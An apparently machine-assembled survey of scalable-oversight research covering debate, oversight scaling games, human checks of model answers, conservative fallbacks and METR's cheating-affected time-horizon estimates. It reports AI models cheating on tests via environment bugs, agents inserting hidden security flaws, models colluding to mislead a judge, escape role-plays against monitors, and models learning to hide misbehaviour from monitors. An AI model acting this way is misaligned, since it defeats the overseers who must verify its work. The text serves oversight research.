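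Retraining can be worthwhile even if no evaluator becomes robust. Gao and colleagues' formula for iterated training predicts a gain even when each new reward model is as exploitable as the last, as long as the developer keeps supplying new labels.

### Who labels the next round

Every repair in this section needed a source of correct labels, and outside Go these were never free. Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour over four months and had experts settle nearly 1,000 disputed entries in each of the last two rounds. Agreement among the people checking the entries fell from 0.815 to about 0.5 over the same period. The drop is probably partly due to the growing share of implicit hate, on which people disagree more. Some of the classifier's remaining errors in the later rounds therefore came from disagreement over the labels, which further retraining cannot remove.

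Bukharin and colleagues avoided human labelling by assuming that an ordinary answer was better than any answer on which the two reward models sharply disagreed. Human checks largely supported this assumption, but the method can't find a fault that both reward models share. Using a stronger model as the judge might not help. For the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people confirmed 83% of the mistakes, while Llama 405B, a much larger language model, confirmed only 24%. The figures come from different samples, and Llama had to give the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, but such a wide gap suggests Llama overlooked flaws people could see.

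Deng and colleagues give each rewritten text the same label as its original, and the generator earns a reward whenever the classifier contradicts that label. If the generator softens a threat until it is no longer a threat, a classifier that correctly passes the text counts as fooled, and the next round trains it to flag harmless text. Deng and colleagues filter the generated data to limit such problems, but the filter has to be able to tell whether the text is still harmful.

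If even people can't tell whether a response is toxic, another round of retraining on their labels would teach the evaluator their mistakes. Its measured error rate could still fall, because the same people would label the test set.

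## Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

Scalable oversight gives a weak evaluator help, usually from other models, in judging a stronger model's output. A toxicity classifier scores text without such help, so its failures don't show that an evaluator with help would also fail. In experiments, help often makes a weak judge more accurate, but in two studies that allow the comparison, the judges generally did no better than they would have by accepting the stronger model's answer.

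### Kinds of help

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the experiments reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

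In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises the answer. This is easier for the weak model than solving the task or judging the result, because it only has to suggest a useful direction. The comments improved strong models' results on reasoning and alignment tests, but the gains depended heavily on the quality of the critiques.

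Other methods divide up the work. Iterated amplification splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the result. These models have done well in mathematics, where people or programs can check individual steps, but the steps in open-ended work are often harder to check. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls it premature to rank these methods for AI systems that act on their own.

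*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Whether help from model critics will keep up with the models that need supervising depends on which effect is stronger.

Davinci003 and Qwen3-4B caught more toxic text when researchers explained what it implied, but those explanations were correct. A model told to find the insult in a reply might find one even in a harmless reply, so the evaluator would also need an argument that the reply is harmless.

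### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability of each. Up to 14 language models played each game in both roles, and each model received a separate Elo rating for each role.

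Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half of its games when the ratings are equal, about 24% when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

That holds for a 400-point deficit within one game. A 400-point gap in general capability can lead to a very different result, because general capability may matter a great deal in one game and hardly at all in another. Engels and colleagues used each model's Chatbot Arena rating as a rough measure of general capability, and assumed that skill at a game depends on it in three phases:

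- Below some minimum, the model can't play properly, and slightly more capability makes no difference.
- Between the minimum and a maximum, its rating in the game rises in a straight line. The slope is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general capability.
- Above the maximum, it already plays as well as the game allows. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

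They checked this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three phases, though some of the weaker models deviated.

A made-up example shows how much the slope matters. Suppose an overseer is 150 points ahead in the game against an equally capable opponent, then faces one with 400 more points of general capability. If the opponent's slope is 0.25, it gains 100 points in the game, so the overseer is still 50 points ahead and wins 57% of the time. If the slope is 2, the opponent gains 800 points, and the overseer wins about 2% of the time.

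### Four games, and what the success rates mean

In Debate, the overseer is a judge who reads three rounds of argument between two models. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden fault to a program and another audits it. In Wargames, a role-play, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general capability.

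| Game | Overseer's rating as general capability rose | Opponent's rating as general capability rose | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rose | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rose | Rose less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rose slightly | Rose steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rose | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is higher than the other games' mostly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues note that random play almost never wins the other games.

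The more encouraging result for Debate is that judges improved with capability while debaters did not. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that every judge got equally hard questions, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments. If so, their advantage would disappear on questions too hard for any judge to answer alone, where debate would be needed most.

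In the role-play, more capable opponents hardly did better than less capable ones, so the overseer's low success rate probably reflects a game that favours the opponent whatever the capability gap. On the coding task, more capable opponents won more often because they were more likely to produce a working fault. The overseer was just as likely to find a working fault when it came from a stronger opponent. An overseer can therefore lose more often to stronger models even if it is no worse at detecting any given fault.

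All four success rates are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 300 points apart. Engels and colleagues also prompted the opponents to misbehave but didn't train them against the overseers. Such training made Wen and colleagues' toxicity generator much better at evading the BAD classifier, so a trained opponent could do considerably better than these estimates suggest.

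### Crossing the gap in several steps

The success rates also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated this overall chance for up to 20 steps, without running such a chain, and reported the best result for each game.

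Extra steps help only if the game already favours the overseer. Suppose both players gain one point in the game for each point of general capability, and are evenly matched when equally capable. An overseer crossing a 400-point gap in one step succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time.

Now suppose the overseer is 400 points ahead of an equally capable opponent. One step across the gap succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. A third step lowers the overall chance to 56%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

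Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps could depend on one another, so errors could accumulate or partly cancel.

### People who trusted a model that was usually right

The games involved only models, whereas Recchia and colleagues tested people. The participants knew that the model they were checking was usually but not always right, which is closer to ordinary use than consultancy experiments in which the model argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the model scores 50% in those experiments, but when the model is usually right, that strategy is hard to improve on.

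In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to an OpenAI chatbot. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Half of these people first read arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned test found no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. The people who had read both sides also showed the sort of caution an overseer needs, as they were less inclined to move towards the model's answer.

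When people reached the right answer despite the chatbot's error, they had often got the chatbot to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt this would work on a more capable model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

The second study gave people much more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

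The list didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. A separate group of only ten people, who researched the questions without AI help, also scored 73%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. The help may just have been poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would usefully guide a non-expert.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong argument usually contains some true statements, and confirming those may have made the conclusion seem more reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' model misled teachers and editors who had three minutes per question, but these results suggest that more time alone may not be enough.

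In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy requires no skill at evaluating the model's claims, and it will help less as models come to know whatever their overseers know.

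### Letting the models settle their disagreement

If weak judges are bad at deciding who won an argument, the models arguing could try to resolve it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. For up to five turns, each model read the other's arguments, looked for the point the disagreement depended on, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave the final answer.

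The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Separate arguments" means the judge read a case from each model, but neither model responded to the other.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
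| Better of the two models, alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Every kind of help greatly improved on the judge's own answers, partly because it narrowed the choice. With the choice narrowed to two likely answers, guessing between them would have scored 50%, slightly more than debate did. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, but overall it did slightly worse than always accepting the better model's answer.

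The judge also rarely decided the answer. The two models agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers that Jiang and colleagues counted. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the right answer. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong one. Judges there were right about 38% of the time after the discussion, compared with 57% when the two models argued separately.

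Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap. They also assume the models are honest. Two models that shared a fault, or colluded to deceive the judge, could agree on a false answer, and a judge that accepts 605 of 607 agreements would offer almost no protection. The method makes better use of two strong models but leaves the weak evaluator with little power to supervise either.

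Debate did relatively better with stronger judges. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but lost by about 3 points for stronger ones. Hearing both sides may only be useful to a judge that is already fairly capable.

### Weak overseers with a safe fallback

An overseer doesn't have to identify the right answer if it can fall back on a safe one. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested this approach on 300 coding tasks. For each task, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, or changes to a program, with different amounts of effort. The researchers secretly told the agent to include a security flaw in the most thorough patch about half the time. The lowest-effort patch, which never contained a deliberate flaw, served as the fallback.

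Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The method then chose the patch with the highest value of

U − λ · Δ

where U measures the effort behind the patch, Δ is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback, and λ sets how cautious the method is. After each task, λ changed by

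η · (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 if the chosen patch contained a deliberate flaw and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A bad patch therefore makes the method more cautious, and a run of good ones makes it less so. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run share of bad patches can't exceed the target, even if the tasks come in the worst possible order.

With a 5% target, 5.0% of the chosen patches contained a deliberate flaw, whereas always choosing the most thorough patch would have given 55.0%. But the method solved only 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for always choosing the most thorough patch and 12.0% for always using the fallback.

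Overman and Bayati conclude that weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent, but the overseers' scores may have contributed little. Suppose a developer ignored the scores, used the most thorough patch for a randomly chosen 1 in 11 tasks, and used the fallback for the rest. About 5% of the chosen patches would again contain a flaw, and about 13.5% of the tasks would be solved, only two or three fewer out of 300 than with the scores. Most of the protection came from the fallback and from knowing, after every task, whether the chosen patch was bad.

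The researchers could know this because they had requested the flaws themselves. They acknowledge that real users often learn the truth in only some cases, or rely on another judge that makes mistakes. Random errors in either direction tend to cancel out over time, but consistent errors do not. If the judge noticed only half of the bad patches, the method would hold the reported rate at 5% while the true rate settled near 10%. The guarantee also covers an average over many decisions, so it is poorly suited to rare disasters.

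### A test result that depended on how to score cheating

Even on software tasks with automatic tests, it can be hard to tell whether a model succeeded. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

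The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
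| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Part of the difficulty resembles a definition gap, since people could disagree about what a rule-breaking attempt shows about ability. The lowest estimate also depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating attempt it missed would have counted as an honest success.

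METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. But optimizing against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for, so METR would not necessarily be reassured if future models appeared to misbehave much less.

### When no better judge is available

A person who slowly reads a toxic reply and the conversation around it can usually see what is wrong with the reply. Scalable oversight is mainly for cases in which no available judge can reliably do this. This main difference between the two problems matters more than whether the generator is larger than its evaluator. Kang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter generator was not larger than its evaluator.

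Experiments on scalable oversight can only imitate this situation, because researchers need the right answers to measure accuracy. Jiang and colleagues used published questions with answer keys, and Overman and Bayati knew which patches contained deliberate flaws. In some debate experiments, the judge can't see the passage under debate, but Jiang and colleagues consider this information gap a poor substitute for a gap in capability. A method that works in these experiments may not work on questions that nobody can answer.

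Defenders of the toxicity comparison can reply that automated evaluators do most of the judging in practice. A reward model or classifier can score every output during training, while people can read only a small share. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that human supervision scales poorly when an AI system acts faster than people can review its work. If only an automated evaluator checks an output, it makes no difference that a careful reader would have objected to it.

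This is a good argument about individual outputs, but a developer can use careful readers to check the evaluator as a whole. If 5% of the replies that a classifier passes are toxic, the developer can usually estimate that rate to within about two percentage points by having people read 400 of them at random, and can then retrain the classifier or stop relying on it. Sampling works much worse for rare faults, since 400 replies would probably contain no example of a fault that occurs once in 10,000. The comparison is therefore strongest for rare and serious failures, which careful people could recognize but would probably not find in time.

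A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often readers object, but it doesn't help detect a fault that no available reader can recognize.
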